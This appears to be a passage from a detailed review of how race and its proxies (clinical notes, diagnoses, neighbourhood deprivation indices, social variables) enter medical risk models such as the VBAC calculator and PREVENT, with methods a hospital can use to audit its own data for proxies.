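Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted Boston notes to 42 physicians and asked them to guess each patient's race. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and for about three quarters of the notes they called their answer a complete guess. When they said they had "some idea", they did worse, at 40%. The researchers conclude that a doctor checking a model's output probably couldn't tell if the model was relying on race.

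The test can't support a comparison between doctors and models, although the conclusion may be right. The researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified wrongly and two that it was unsure about. The model would have scored about 50% on these ten notes, slightly worse than the doctors. The doctors also saw only one note per patient, while the classifier with the AUC of 0.83 used all of each patient's notes, an average of 24 in Boston.

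### From notes to treatment decisions

To test whether a model would use the information about race that remains in redacted notes, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults from the Boston data and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment. Among patients with the condition, they made treatment less common for Black patients than for white patients, for example 70% versus 80%. They then trained a model to predict treatment from the condition and the redacted notes.

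When the simulated doctors treated Black patients 10 percentage points less often, the model recommended treatment for them about 3 points less often. When the doctors' gap was 30 points, the model's was nearly 10.

That is about what one would expect from an AUC of 0.83. When the notes leave a patient's race uncertain, a model will estimate a chance of treatment between the Black rate and the white rate, depending on the notes. With equal numbers of Black and white patients and normally distributed scores within each group, notes this informative would support an average probability of being white of about 66% for white patients and 34% for Black patients. The difference is 32 points, so the model would reproduce roughly a third of the bias. It would reproduce less with less informative notes, and all of it with a race field.

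The simulation isolates one effect, because nothing else in the notes affected who got treatment. Real notes contain a lot of information about who needs treatment, and a model might put more weight on that. It might also pick up more of the bias if doctors write differently about patients they are less inclined to treat.

### Newer work on notes

Later results on race, such as those of Liu and colleagues described earlier, are mostly weaker, partly because the tasks were harder. Nurses are also more likely to mention a patient's rash or husband in notes that cover an entire stay.

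Researchers have also begun to look for representations of race inside language models. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Using summaries from the same Boston hospital, it identified features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models that predict a patient's race. If such a feature is reliable, a hospital could check whether it activates on a note that doesn't mention race, which would be more direct than searching the note for words that might indicate race.

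### The caesarean calculator

Developers of an American tool for pregnant women took race out of its formula and put a diagnosis in. After a caesarean, a woman can plan another one or try for a vaginal birth, known as a VBAC. Both can be safe, but a failed attempt at vaginal birth ends in an unplanned caesarean, with more complications. In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of research hospitals, published the tool, which estimates the chance of a successful VBAC. Its inputs at the time included age, body mass index, the reason for the earlier caesarean, and race and ethnicity. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed it.

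The race and ethnicity terms lowered Black and Latina women's scores by 5 to 15 percentage points, according to the UCSF Bixby Center's *A patient-led approach to vaginal birth after c-section*. The reduction mattered most for scores near 60%. *Automating Racism* explains that women who scored below 60% and tried for a vaginal birth had twice the complication rate of women with similar scores who planned a caesarean, so doctors had a reason to advise against trying. A Black woman could score 58% with the same history that gave a white woman 68%.

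The MFMU Network dropped race and ethnicity from its model for predicting vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) in 2021. The developers refitted the model to 11,687 births, 74% of them successful VBACs, and discarded variables that weren't statistically significant. The new model keeps height, weight before pregnancy, age, the reason for the earlier caesarean and past births. Taller women have higher scores and heavier women lower ones. It also includes chronic high blood pressure that needs medication, which lowers the score. Its AUC was 0.75, the same as when race was included. The current version, on the network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* page, dates from November 2023 but still relies on births between 1999 and 2002.

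High blood pressure is more common among Black patients, and Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* that patterns of illness can stand in for race after developers remove it. High blood pressure may have replaced race this way in the new model, which Tschantz would call substitution. One could test for this by putting race back into the new model and seeing whether the weight on high blood pressure shrinks. The equal AUCs don't settle the question, because they would also be equal if race had never added much to the predictions. One large difference between the two inputs is that the race term lowered every Black woman's score, while the new term lowers scores only for women on medication for high blood pressure, whatever their race.

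McNealey, Steimle and Garcia, in *Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, argue that revising the calculator made things worse. They applied the old and new versions to 451 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 85% of them Black, and counted a score of 60% or more as a recommendation to try for a vaginal birth. Of the 282 women who met that cutoff on the old calculator, 118 fell below it on the new one. Only 8 of the other 169 rose to 60% or more.

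These figures are hard to accept because they imply that the old calculator discouraged about a third of the Black patients but more than half of everyone else. Its race term should have had the opposite effect, unless the groups had very different birth histories. Treated high blood pressure is also probably too rare in pregnancy to account for all 118 women who changed category. McNealey and colleagues didn't check the scores against the births that followed, so their results can't show which calculator was more accurate.

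Studies that compared predictions with actual births favour the revised calculator. In *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2023), 910 women at one city hospital tried for a vaginal birth and 73% succeeded. Among those who succeeded, the old calculator gave most Black and Hispanic women a 35% to 65% chance, while the new one gave most women in every group a chance above 65%. Treated high blood pressure didn't significantly predict the outcome at this hospital. *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) found AUCs of 0.74 for the old calculator and 0.75 for the new one among 457 patients, and better calibration for the new one. Only about 37 of these patients were Black, too few to say much about calibration within that group.

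The new calculator could be miscalibrated in the other direction, giving some groups scores that are too high. The 2023 study mostly looked only at women who succeeded, which can't reveal this error. At that hospital, 61% of Black women who tried for a vaginal birth had one, compared with 81% of Asian women. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports national success rates of 67.0% for Black women and 77.2% for white women. Unless the remaining inputs account for that 10-point gap, the new scores will be too high for Black women, too low for white women, or both.

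Critics of the old calculator would answer that the gap isn't caused by Black women's bodies. Doctors and midwives decide when a labour has gone on too long, so a "failed" attempt, which the model is trained to predict, is partly their decision. Clinicians' decisions also affect the remaining inputs. Rubashkin (2022) argues that use of the calculator has never been race neutral, even after the revision, and points to the higher rate of caesareans among Black and Hispanic women. A previous vaginal birth raises a woman's score, but a woman whose doctors were quick to operate has had fewer chances to have one.

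The revision seems to have changed little in practice. Hikade and colleagues compared national trends before and after it and found no change in how many women tried for a vaginal birth or how many had one, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups.

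## Do social determinants replace race in a model, or stand in for it?

The developers of the caesarean calculator replaced race with a diagnosis. Other developers have used *social determinants of health*, which are facts about how patients live, such as their income, housing, insurance and neighbourhood. If these circumstances are why race was predictive, a model that includes them shouldn't need race. But many of them are also proxies for race, so they could bring it back into the model without anyone noticing.

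### What hospitals know about how patients live

Some social data describe the patient, and hospital staff collect them at registration or with a screening questionnaire. Other data describe the place where the patient lives, and software looks them up from the address.

Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Characterization and Racial Stratification of Social Determinants of Health*, checked how complete the data on social determinants were for 12.7 million American adults with type 2 diabetes. Every patient's record had a preferred language and a neighbourhood score, and more than 90% had a marital status. But only 7.6% to 24.6% of patients, depending on race or ethnicity, had answers to questions about food, transport, housing or money.

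White patients generally had the fullest records. For example, 13.5% had an answer about stress, compared with 7.4% of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. But staff recorded whether a patient drank for 80% of white patients and, after adjustment for age and sex, about 83% of Black patients, although Black patients were less likely to drink. Kukhareva and colleagues suspect that stereotypes affected whom staff asked.

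A gap of three percentage points is almost useless for predicting race (AUC 0.515). Treating a blank as "no problem" is a bigger concern, because Black, Hispanic and Native American patients who did answer reported more unmet needs than white patients. A model built that way will miss many of the patients with the most problems. Horsfall and colleagues describe a diabetes model in which unstable housing was a particularly strong predictor of hospital stays, but 58% of patients had no housing data.

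Neighbourhood scores have no such gaps, which is a large part of their appeal. The Area Deprivation Index combines census measures of income, education, employment and housing. The Social Deprivation Index uses seven similar measures, including car ownership and overcrowding. The Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), which American officials use to plan for disasters, combines 16 measures in four themes. One theme is the share of residents who belong to racial and ethnic minorities, so a developer who replaces race with the full SVI puts the racial make-up of the patient's neighbourhood into the model.

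### A score can be wrong about the patient and still track race

Suppose a city has two districts with 1,000 adults each, and Black and white residents of the same district are equally likely to be poor.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 800 | 100 |
| White residents | 200 | 900 |
| Poor residents | 400 | 100 |

A deprivation index rates East as deprived and West as well off. If a model treats everyone in East as poor and everyone in West as not poor, it is wrong about 700 of the 2,000 adults. Epidemiologists call the assumption that a person matches the average of their area the *ecological fallacy*. But a classifier that guesses everyone in East is Black and everyone in West is white is wrong about only 300 of them.

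The district has an AUC of 0.70 for predicting poverty and 0.85 for predicting race, by the formula for yes-or-no entries. Asking each person whether they are poor would give an AUC of only 0.61 for race. So a hospital in this city that used the district score instead of patients' own incomes would give its model less information about poverty and more about race.

The result depends on segregation. If both districts were 45% Black and poverty stayed the same, knowing a patient's district would not help predict their race. The result also depends on the size of the area, because a single score for the whole city would not help predict a patient's race or poverty.

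Real scores fall between these cases. In the diabetes data, the socioeconomic part of the SVI averaged 0.66 for Black patients and 0.46 for white patients, which implies an AUC of about 0.69 for telling the two groups apart. The theme for minority residents gives about 0.76 for the same comparison and about 0.84 for Hispanic versus white patients. These AUCs are rough because they assume the scores follow a bell curve, which they can't do exactly. Asian patients had a lower average socioeconomic score than white patients, 0.39, so the index would push their predictions in the opposite direction from those of Black patients.

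Leaving racial make-up out of an index doesn't remove the link. Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms*, compare the SDI with an index of racial and economic segregation. For each area, the segregation index is

ICE = (affluent white residents − low-income non-white residents) / all residents

The SDI includes no measure of race, but its correlation with ICE across American census tracts has a magnitude of 0.81. Some of that correlation comes from income, which both indices use.

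### Why shrinking the race term settles little

The argument for using social variables instead of race is that they may cause the health differences between racial groups. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study of 48,170 Americans in which Black participants had 60% higher premature mortality than white participants. Adjusting for income, food security, education and other social conditions removed the entire difference. Foryciarz and colleagues add that race is an imperfect proxy for these conditions, and that using it encourages doctors to treat race as biological. Hospitals can also act on some social conditions, such as a patient's lack of transport.

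Researchers often test whether social determinants can replace race by adding social variables to a model that includes race and checking whether the weight on race shrinks. It will shrink if social conditions cause the difference between groups. But it can also shrink just because a social variable tracks race, especially if the developers measured race badly or used a fitting method that spreads weight among correlated inputs.

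A better check is whether the social variable still predicts the outcome among patients of the same race. If it doesn't, the variable is a proxy for race by Prince and Schwarcz's test, as immigration status probably was in the British lung-function equation.

### Hospital admission for covid-19

Howell, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Race Versus Social Determinants of Health in COVID-19 Hospitalization Prediction*, ran both checks on 2,745 Black and white patients at an academic medical centre in Alabama who had tested positive for COVID-19 in 2020. The basic model predicted hospital admission from age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure, blood sugar and blood fats. The social variables were marital status, insurance, the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) of the patient's census tract, how rural the tract was, and whether the government had designated the area as short of health professionals.

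| Inputs | AUC for admission | Odds ratio for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical measurements | 0.767 | |
| + race | 0.777 | 2.10 |
| + social variables | 0.809 | |
| + race and social variables | 0.811 | 1.28 |

Among patients with similar clinical measurements, the odds of admission were about twice as high for Black patients as for white patients. Adding the social variables to the model removed about two thirds of this difference on the log-odds scale. These variables also improved the model much more than race did, and adding race to them brought almost no further improvement. Howell and colleagues conclude that social vulnerability, not biology, drove most of the difference between the groups. They call the remaining effect of race non-significant, but the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.65, so the effect could still be sizeable.

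The same social variables are good proxies for race. The AUCs below come from the patient counts in the paper.

| Social variable | Black patients | White patients | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SVI | 58.8% | 14.6% | 0.77 (using all three levels) |
| Area short of health professionals | 57.5% | 7.7% | 0.75 |
| Not married | 60.3% | 30.7% | 0.65 |
| No private insurance | 48.3% | 38.1% | 0.55 |

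The two neighbourhood measures separate the groups far better than insurance does, as in the imaginary city. One of them alone comes close to Liao and Voldman's 0.83 in Boston. So Howell and colleagues' third model is race-blind only in that it has no race field.

The Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) was more than a substitute for race. In separate models for Black and white patients, a higher SVI was associated with admission in both groups, to a mostly similar degree. A pure proxy for race would not have been associated with admission within either group. Adding the social variables also reduced the share of admitted Black patients whom the model missed. The model still ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients (AUC 0.781 vs. 0.821), perhaps because it included no measure of factors such as discrimination.

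Social variables have not accounted for the effect of race in every study. *Socioeconomic status and risk of COVID-19 hospitalization* (2025), a study of volunteers from across the United States, found that race, income and neighbourhood deprivation were each strongly associated with admission after adjustment for the others.

An index can also stand in for a neighbourhood's racial make-up rather than the patient's race. *Inclusion of Race and Ethnicity With Neighborhood Socioeconomic Deprivation* (Wong, Brown and Washington, 2023) studied 19,495 California veterans with covid-19, using a state index that leaves out racial segregation. Both Black and white veterans had higher rates of hospital admission in neighbourhoods with worse scores. After adjustment for Black segregation, the link remained only for Black veterans. For white veterans, the index seems to have been measuring something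 about segregated neighbourhoods.

### Community data in intensive care

Social data improved models much less for patients who were already in hospital. In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) linked MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, to three public collections of community data: the SVI, a ranking of counties by health, and a set of more than 1,300 variables. They predicted death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days and death within a year for 42,665 adults who had been in intensive care.

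Models using only community data had AUCs below 0.60. Adding community data to the hospital data didn't improve the AUC or AUPRC for any collection or model type tested. The result was the same in All of Us, a national research database, where the AUC for readmission was 0.60 with or without the community data.

Yang and colleagues report better calibration and fewer false alarms in some models. For readmission, adding the SVI cut the false positive rate from 0.35 to 0.27, but the model also found fewer of the patients who were readmitted. Since the model ranked patients no better, the SVI may have done little more than lower the scores, which a developer could do without social data. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.39 to 0.35, so the model was still badly calibrated.

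The abstract also says that community data can make models fairer for specific groups. The evidence comes from 81 comparisons in each of five groups of patients with diabetes. Yang and colleagues compared models with and without community data on three measures (calibration, false positives and the share of true cases found), across three outcomes and nine combinations of data. These are the totals of the significant changes they list.

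| Patients with diabetes | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3 |
| Black | 7 | 7 |
| Over 75 | 5 | 1 |
| Female | 3 | 1 |
| Not English-speaking | 3 | 2 |

Of the 405 comparisons, 33 were significant at the 5% level, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone. Many of the comparisons overlap, so this isn't strong evidence of a real effect. The results for patients over 75 look the most promising. For Black patients, the community data worsened the models as often as it improved them.

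The results may be weak partly because the areas were too large. Yang and colleagues say they used county-level data to protect patients' privacy, although a table in the paper describes two of the three sources as census-tract data. A county score is like a single score for the whole imaginary city. Using such large areas would also explain why the community variables correlated only weakly with race in Boston, while the SVI tracked race closely in Alabama.

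Another reason may be timing. *Influence of social deprivation index on in-hospital outcomes of COVID-19* found that the index didn't improve predictions of death among more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals (the AUC was 0.80 without it and 0.81 with it). The same research group had earlier linked the index to hospital admission. Poverty may affect who becomes ill enough to be admitted, but by then blood tests and vital signs already show how ill they are.

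Community data may be more useful for checking a model than as input to it. In Boston, false alarms about readmission were more common for patients from areas with lower incomes, less schooling and more commuting by public transport, as well as for patients who were Black, female or older. A hospital can compare false alarm rates across these groups without giving the model any of those variables.

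### A heart-risk score with an optional neighbourhood index

The American Heart Association replaced race with clinical and social variables when it updated its heart risk equations in 2023. The older Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, had separate versions for Black and white patients. The new equations, called PREVENT, are separate for men and women but don't use race. They add kidney function, and doctors can also enter a zip code, which supplies the Social Deprivation Index (SDI). According to the association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions*, these variables capture risk well enough to make race unnecessary. The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure recommends PREVENT for deciding when to start treatment in milder cases. For statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), the association advised doctors to keep using the older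 equations until new guidance came out.

The SDI probably contributes less to PREVENT than Horsfall and colleagues suggest when they cite the equations as evidence that even an imprecise social measure can replace race. In the developers' data, adding the SDI together with two laboratory tests raised the concordance by only 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. The equations also predict reasonably well without the SDI. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026) tested the basic version on 1,998 people in Baltimore, 56% of them Black. That version predicted deaths from heart disease and stroke with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the older equations.

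Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, calculated both scores for 50,123 primary-care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The average ten-year risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6% overall, and from 8.5% to 3.8% for Black patients. Including the SDI lowered scores only for patients who weren't Black, so the index acted partly as a race term, raising Black patients' scores relative to other patients'.

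Social determinants did not fully replace race in the PREVENT cardiovascular risk equations. Among patients not already taking statins, the number whose risk reached the 7.5% cut-off for treatment was 78.2% lower with PREVENT than with the old equations, and 81.2% lower among Black patients. Because PREVENT gives lower scores, some cardiologists want to lower the cut-off to between 3% and 5%. At 3%, 32.7% more white patients would qualify than under the old equations, but 4.7% fewer Black patients would.

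Whether this harms Black patients depends on whether the old scores were right, and Wright and colleagues had no data on later heart attacks to check them against. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025), which covered more than 361,000 patients, found that the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group and that PREVENT's estimates were much closer. If so, some Black patients had qualified because their scores were too high. But Wright and colleagues cite a smaller study in which PREVENT underestimated risk for white, Black and Hispanic people.

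Some developers have kept race in their models. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) rejects the SDI because of the ecological fallacy. In its data, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The paper estimates that removing race would make a typical Black patient's predicted risk about three percentage points too low. That estimate comes from deleting the race term without refitting the model. In a refitted model, other variables would probably make up some of the difference by acting as proxies for race.

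Using each patient's own circumstances would avoid the ecological fallacy, but it hasn't helped much so far. Downie and colleagues had no zip codes, so they added participants' own poverty, education, home ownership and employment to PREVENT. Only unemployment predicted deaths beyond the score. People without a job had more than three times the risk, but adding employment improved the predictions only modestly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The study had just 55 deaths from heart disease and stroke, so it could easily have missed a real gain. About half of the unemployed participants said they were out of work because of disability or poor health, so for them the variable may have measured illness as much as hardship.

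### Social details in a language model's triage

A language model can receive social information as ordinary sentences, without a developer ever deciding how much weight it should get. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested how such sentences affect urgency ratings. With help from ChatGPT, Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence about each of 32 characteristics, including insurance, language, neighbourhood poverty and mode of arrival. For insurance, one patient "has comprehensive private insurance coverage", while another is uninsured and has put off care because of the cost.

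Zhang then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate 220 emergency visits from the Boston hospital on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The model rated each visit with no added sentence, with the favourable sentence and with the unfavourable one, while the patient's complaint and vital signs stayed the same.

For three quarters of the characteristics, the favourable and unfavourable sentences produced significantly different average ratings. Unfavourable sentences tended to make patients look more urgent. For some characteristics, both sentences moved the rating in the same direction, perhaps because mentioning the subject was enough to affect it. Zhang shows the size of the shifts only in charts, so it is hard to say how often a patient would have changed category.

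Some of the shifts may be sensible, because some medical information remained in the sentences despite Zhang's attempt to remove it. A patient who has put off care could well be sicker, and one who left hospital within the past two weeks is a reasonable cause for concern. Zhang also didn't check whether the added sentences moved the ratings closer to or further from the triage nurses' ratings. Because every prompt stated the patient's race and gender, the experiment can't show that the model was using social details to infer either one.

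Zhang links the model to race through arrival by ambulance. Among patients whom nurses had rated as equally urgent, white patients were more likely than Black patients to have arrived by ambulance, which the model treated as a sign of severity. That could move white patients up the queue. But if the model also rates poor or uninsured patients as more urgent, and more of those patients are Black, those characteristics would favor Black patients. Zhang didn't measure the combined effect, so the study doesn't show which group would wait longer.

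## How can a hospital find the proxies in its own data?

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ordinary kind of model on data from the Boston hospital that supplied Zhang's emergency visits. The model was built on 376,211 visits to the emergency department and predicts which patients the hospital would admit. Its inputs were age, sex, time and mode of arrival, vital signs, the urgency rating from triage, and the words staff had typed for the patient's main complaint. The version that also received race had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.838 for the version without it.

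The near tie has two possible explanations. Race may add little to a prediction of admission, or the other thousand or so inputs may already carry most of what race would add. An analyst at the hospital can measure how much the inputs reveal about race without opening the model at all. (Whether the model uses that information takes separate tests on the trained model.)

### Checking the race field

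Every later step compares the inputs with recorded race, so errors in that field affect every later step. The Boston records hold race and ethnicity in a single field with 33 different entries. Licoppe and colleagues kept only the first word of each entry, which reduced the 33 to five groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other. An analyst who does the same should write the rule down and count how many patients a different rule would put in another group.

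It also helps to know who filled in the race or ethnicity field. According to *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, clinicians and clerks in England sometimes assume a patient's ethnicity, and later records copy the assumption.

Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, measured the errors by linking the family-practice records of 5.86 million patients, from the database that Cheng and colleagues used, with the patients' own census and survey returns. Race was missing from the medical record for 19.3% of patients. Among patients with a race in both sources, the two disagreed for 8.0%. Practices had recorded two thirds of these patients as white, but only 15% were white according to the census.

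Ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the patients recorded as Hispanic in the census but not by their practice, probably because those ten practices' forms had no box for ethnicity. A hospital can look for similar problems by tabulating race by clinic or registration desk. Practices with few blanks made as many errors as the rest, so a low rate of blanks doesn't show that the records are accurate. Census answers aren't fully reliable either, since 5% of people gave different answers to two Census Bureau questionnaires only a few years apart.

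Few hospitals can link their records to the census, but they can survey a sample of patients to check the recorded race. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* surveyed 117 patients at one medical centre and found that the recorded race was wrong for 13% of them. The sex field can have several meanings, and the same survey can show which one applies.

Errors in the race field usually make the inputs look less revealing than they are. Let a be the share of patients recorded as Black who are white, and b the share of patients recorded as white who are Black. If the errors have nothing to do with the inputs, then

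AUC with recorded race − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (AUC with correct race − ½)

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong and the errors don't depend on the inputs, an AUC of 0.83 falls to 0.80. Errors that do depend on the inputs, for instance because clerks guess a patient's race from their neighbourhood, can raise or lower the AUC.

### Measuring one variable at a time

The simplest screen compares each input with race separately. Two common measures are mutual information and Cramér's V. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a variable reduces uncertainty about race, in bits:

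I = Σ p(x, r) log₂ [ p(x, r) / (p(x) p(r)) ]

Here p(x, r) is the share of patients with value x and race r, and the sum runs over all combinations. Cramér's V comes from the chi-squared statistic (χ²), which measures how far a table of counts departs from what one would expect if the two variables were unrelated:

V = √( χ² / (n (k − 1)) )

where n is the number of patients and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1.

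Sex is an input to the Boston model, and it carries a little information about race. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, which also used emergency visits to this hospital, found that women made 62% of Black patients' visits and 52% of white patients' visits. That gives a Cramér's V of about 0.09 and mutual information of about 0.006 bits, out of the 0.85 bits needed to know whether a patient is Black or white. Age carries more information, since white patients were nine years older (55 against 46). If the standard deviation of age in each group is about 19 years, that gap implies an AUC of roughly 0.63 for predicting race from age.

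V and the AUC both average over all patients, so they can miss a value that is rare but very revealing. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, showed this with 10,000 invented records, a fifth of them from the group of interest. Even when about 92% of the people with a value found in only 1% of records belonged to the group, V was 0.19 and the AUC was 0.51. The two measures can miss a code for sickle cell disease as a proxy for race for the same reason.

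Mutual information is an average over all records, so it can also rank a common value that is weak evidence of race above a rarer value that is stronger evidence. In a standard dataset on American incomes, being born in the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam did, because US birth is weak evidence against being Asian but applies to nearly everybody.

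Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes looking for the most revealing part of each variable instead. The analyst splits a numerical variable into slices, such as tenths, and finds the slice or value with the highest share of group members. That share then has to reach a threshold,

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all patients and B is how many times likelier members are than non-members to fall in the slice. With B at 19, which Sharma uses as an illustration, the threshold is 85% for Black patients in the Boston data (22.4% of visits) and 47% for Asian patients (4.5%). A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder on variables that reveal small groups. For Asian patients it would require a B of about 400.

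Choosing B takes judgement, and Sharma suggests using variables that an organisation has already reviewed and accepted as reference points. The method also raises false alarms, because among a thousand complaint words some will look revealing by chance. Licoppe and colleagues kept any word that appeared at least ten times, but all ten appearances could come from one frequent visitor. It is safer to count patients than visits, and to put a confidence interval around each share.

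Screening variables one at a time can't find combinations that act as proxies. Suppose that half the patients in each of two groups arrive by ambulance and half arrive at night. In one group, all the ambulance arrivals come at night, and in the other, they all come during the day. Neither variable alone is associated with the group, so both measures are zero, but together the variables identify every patient's group. Real data are rarely this neat, but in the lung-function study described earlier, standing and sitting height together probably reveal race better than either does alone.

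### Predicting race from all the inputs

To detect combinations of inputs that together predict race, the analyst runs an attribute-recovery test, which trains a classifier to predict recorded race from everything the admission model receives. Published scores from other hospitals can't replace this test, because the scores depend on the inputs and the patients.

No test patient must also appear in the training data. Some people visit an emergency department many times, and if their visits fall in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what medical images reveal, kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. It also trained a simple and a more flexible classifier, and chose between them on data separate from the test set. One kind of classifier isn't enough, because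 in the study of vital signs described earlier, logistic regression alone would have made the data seem much less revealing than a method based on decision trees showed them to be.

Age and sex make the result harder to interpret. If white patients are nine years older on average, any input that reveals age also reveals race a little. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested this effect with ultrasound scans of the heart. A model predicted whether a patient was white with an AUC of 0.59, or 0.57 when the training data had the same proportion of men in each group. As the researchers skewed the data so that age and sex differed more between the groups, the AUC for race rose towards 0.85, which is roughly how well the scans predict age and sex.

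A hospital can therefore learn more by running the test twice, once on all patients and once on Black and white patients matched for age and sex. The unmatched score shows whether the admission model could distinguish the groups in practice, since the model will be used on unmatched patients. The matched score shows whether anything besides age and sex distinguishes them. Matching can also raise the score, as exact matching on age did for vital signs.

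### What the outcome gives away by itself

An AUC of 0.5 is the wrong standard of comparison here. In the Boston data, 43.4% of white patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 28.6% of Black patients' visits. Anyone who knew only whether the hospital had admitted a patient could therefore guess the patient's race slightly better than chance. He and colleagues give the AUC of that guess as

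AUC = ½ + |difference in outcome rates| / 2

which is the formula for any yes-or-no entry, such as a pregnancy code, with admission as the entry. For Black and white patients it gives ½ + 0.148 / 2, or 0.574. The baseline is different for each pair of groups.

| Groups compared | Admission rates | Baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 43.4%, 28.6% | 0.574 |
| White and Hispanic | 43.4%, 25.0% | 0.592 |
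| White and Asian | 43.4%, 31.1% | 0.561 |
| Black and Hispanic | 28.6%, 25.0% | 0.518 |

The baseline matters because any input that predicts admission will tend to reveal this much about race even if it has no other connection to race. He and colleagues prove that if the inputs contain no information about race beyond what admission provides, no classifier using them can beat the baseline. A recovery AUC of 0.70 for Black and white patients would therefore show that the inputs contain additional information about race, but an AUC of 0.57 would not show that they contain none.

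The baseline has to come from the same visits as the test. Three studies took their patients from the same hospital's emergency department but had different rules about whom to include. The overall admission rate was 37.2% in the data that Licoppe and colleagues used, 46.8% in the study of laboratory testing, and 29.5% in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*.

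### Comparing patients with the same outcome

A more direct way to set the outcome aside is to ask how well the classifier separates Black from white patients among those the hospital admitted, and then among those it sent home. He and colleagues call the weighted average of the two the conditional AUC:

conditional AUC = v₁ × AUC (admitted) + v₀ × AUC (sent home)

Each outcome's weight is its share of all pairs of one Black and one white patient with the same outcome. In the Boston data v₁ is 0.24 and v₀ is 0.76, so the average mostly describes patients who went home. An analyst should report the AUC for each outcome, because the average could hide a high AUC among admitted patients. The classifier can also receive the outcome as an extra input, so that it can use different clues for admitted patients and for those who went home.

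He and colleagues developed these measures on images, not health records. Their medical example used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. Because the two often occur together, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a baseline AUC of 0.886. After the image data were processed to hide the tubes, a classifier could still detect them with an AUC of 0.804. The conditional AUC was 0.771, which shows that the processed data still contained information about the tubes beyond the diagnosis. Comparing 0.804 with the baseline would have missed this leak.

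This can happen because the ordinary AUC also counts pairs of patients with different outcomes. If a classifier ranks patients well within each outcome but badly across outcomes, the bad comparisons lower the ordinary AUC. Calculating the conditional AUC requires only scores, outcomes and group labels, so it works for an admission model too. Nobody seems to have reported it for the Boston emergency data.

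If the conditional AUC were 0.70, the inputs would carry information about race even among patients whom the hospital treated alike, and the difference in admission rates couldn't explain this. A value near 0.5 is weaker evidence, because the inputs may hold no further information about race or the classifier may have been too simple to find it.

Even a high value needs careful interpretation when the outcome is a doctor's decision. If doctors admit Black patients only when they are sicker than the white patients they admit, blood pressure and heart rate will help to tell Black from white patients among the admitted, though they might reveal nothing about race in the department as a whole. In He and colleagues' setting, the recipient of the images is meant to know the diagnosis. Treating admission the same way assumes that the admissions were fair, which is something a hospital would want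 to check.

### Finding which inputs carry the information

If the classifier's score on the recovery test is well above the baseline, the next step is to find the inputs responsible. Removing inputs one at a time, retraining the classifier and measuring the drop in AUC works badly when inputs overlap. Suppose that two measurements each separate Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.76 and have a correlation of 0.9 within each group. By the bell-curve arithmetic used for height, the two together give an AUC of only 0.77. Removing either one lowers the AUC by less than 0.01, so each looks harmless, but removing both lowers it to 0.5.

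*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* isn't about race, but it shows in real data that removing a group of variables can lower a model's performance more than removing any one of them. Its model predicted diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery with an AUC of 0.889. Removing the percentage of weight regained lowered the AUC by 0.055, the largest drop from any single variable. Removing all the measurements taken after surgery together lowered it by 0.129.

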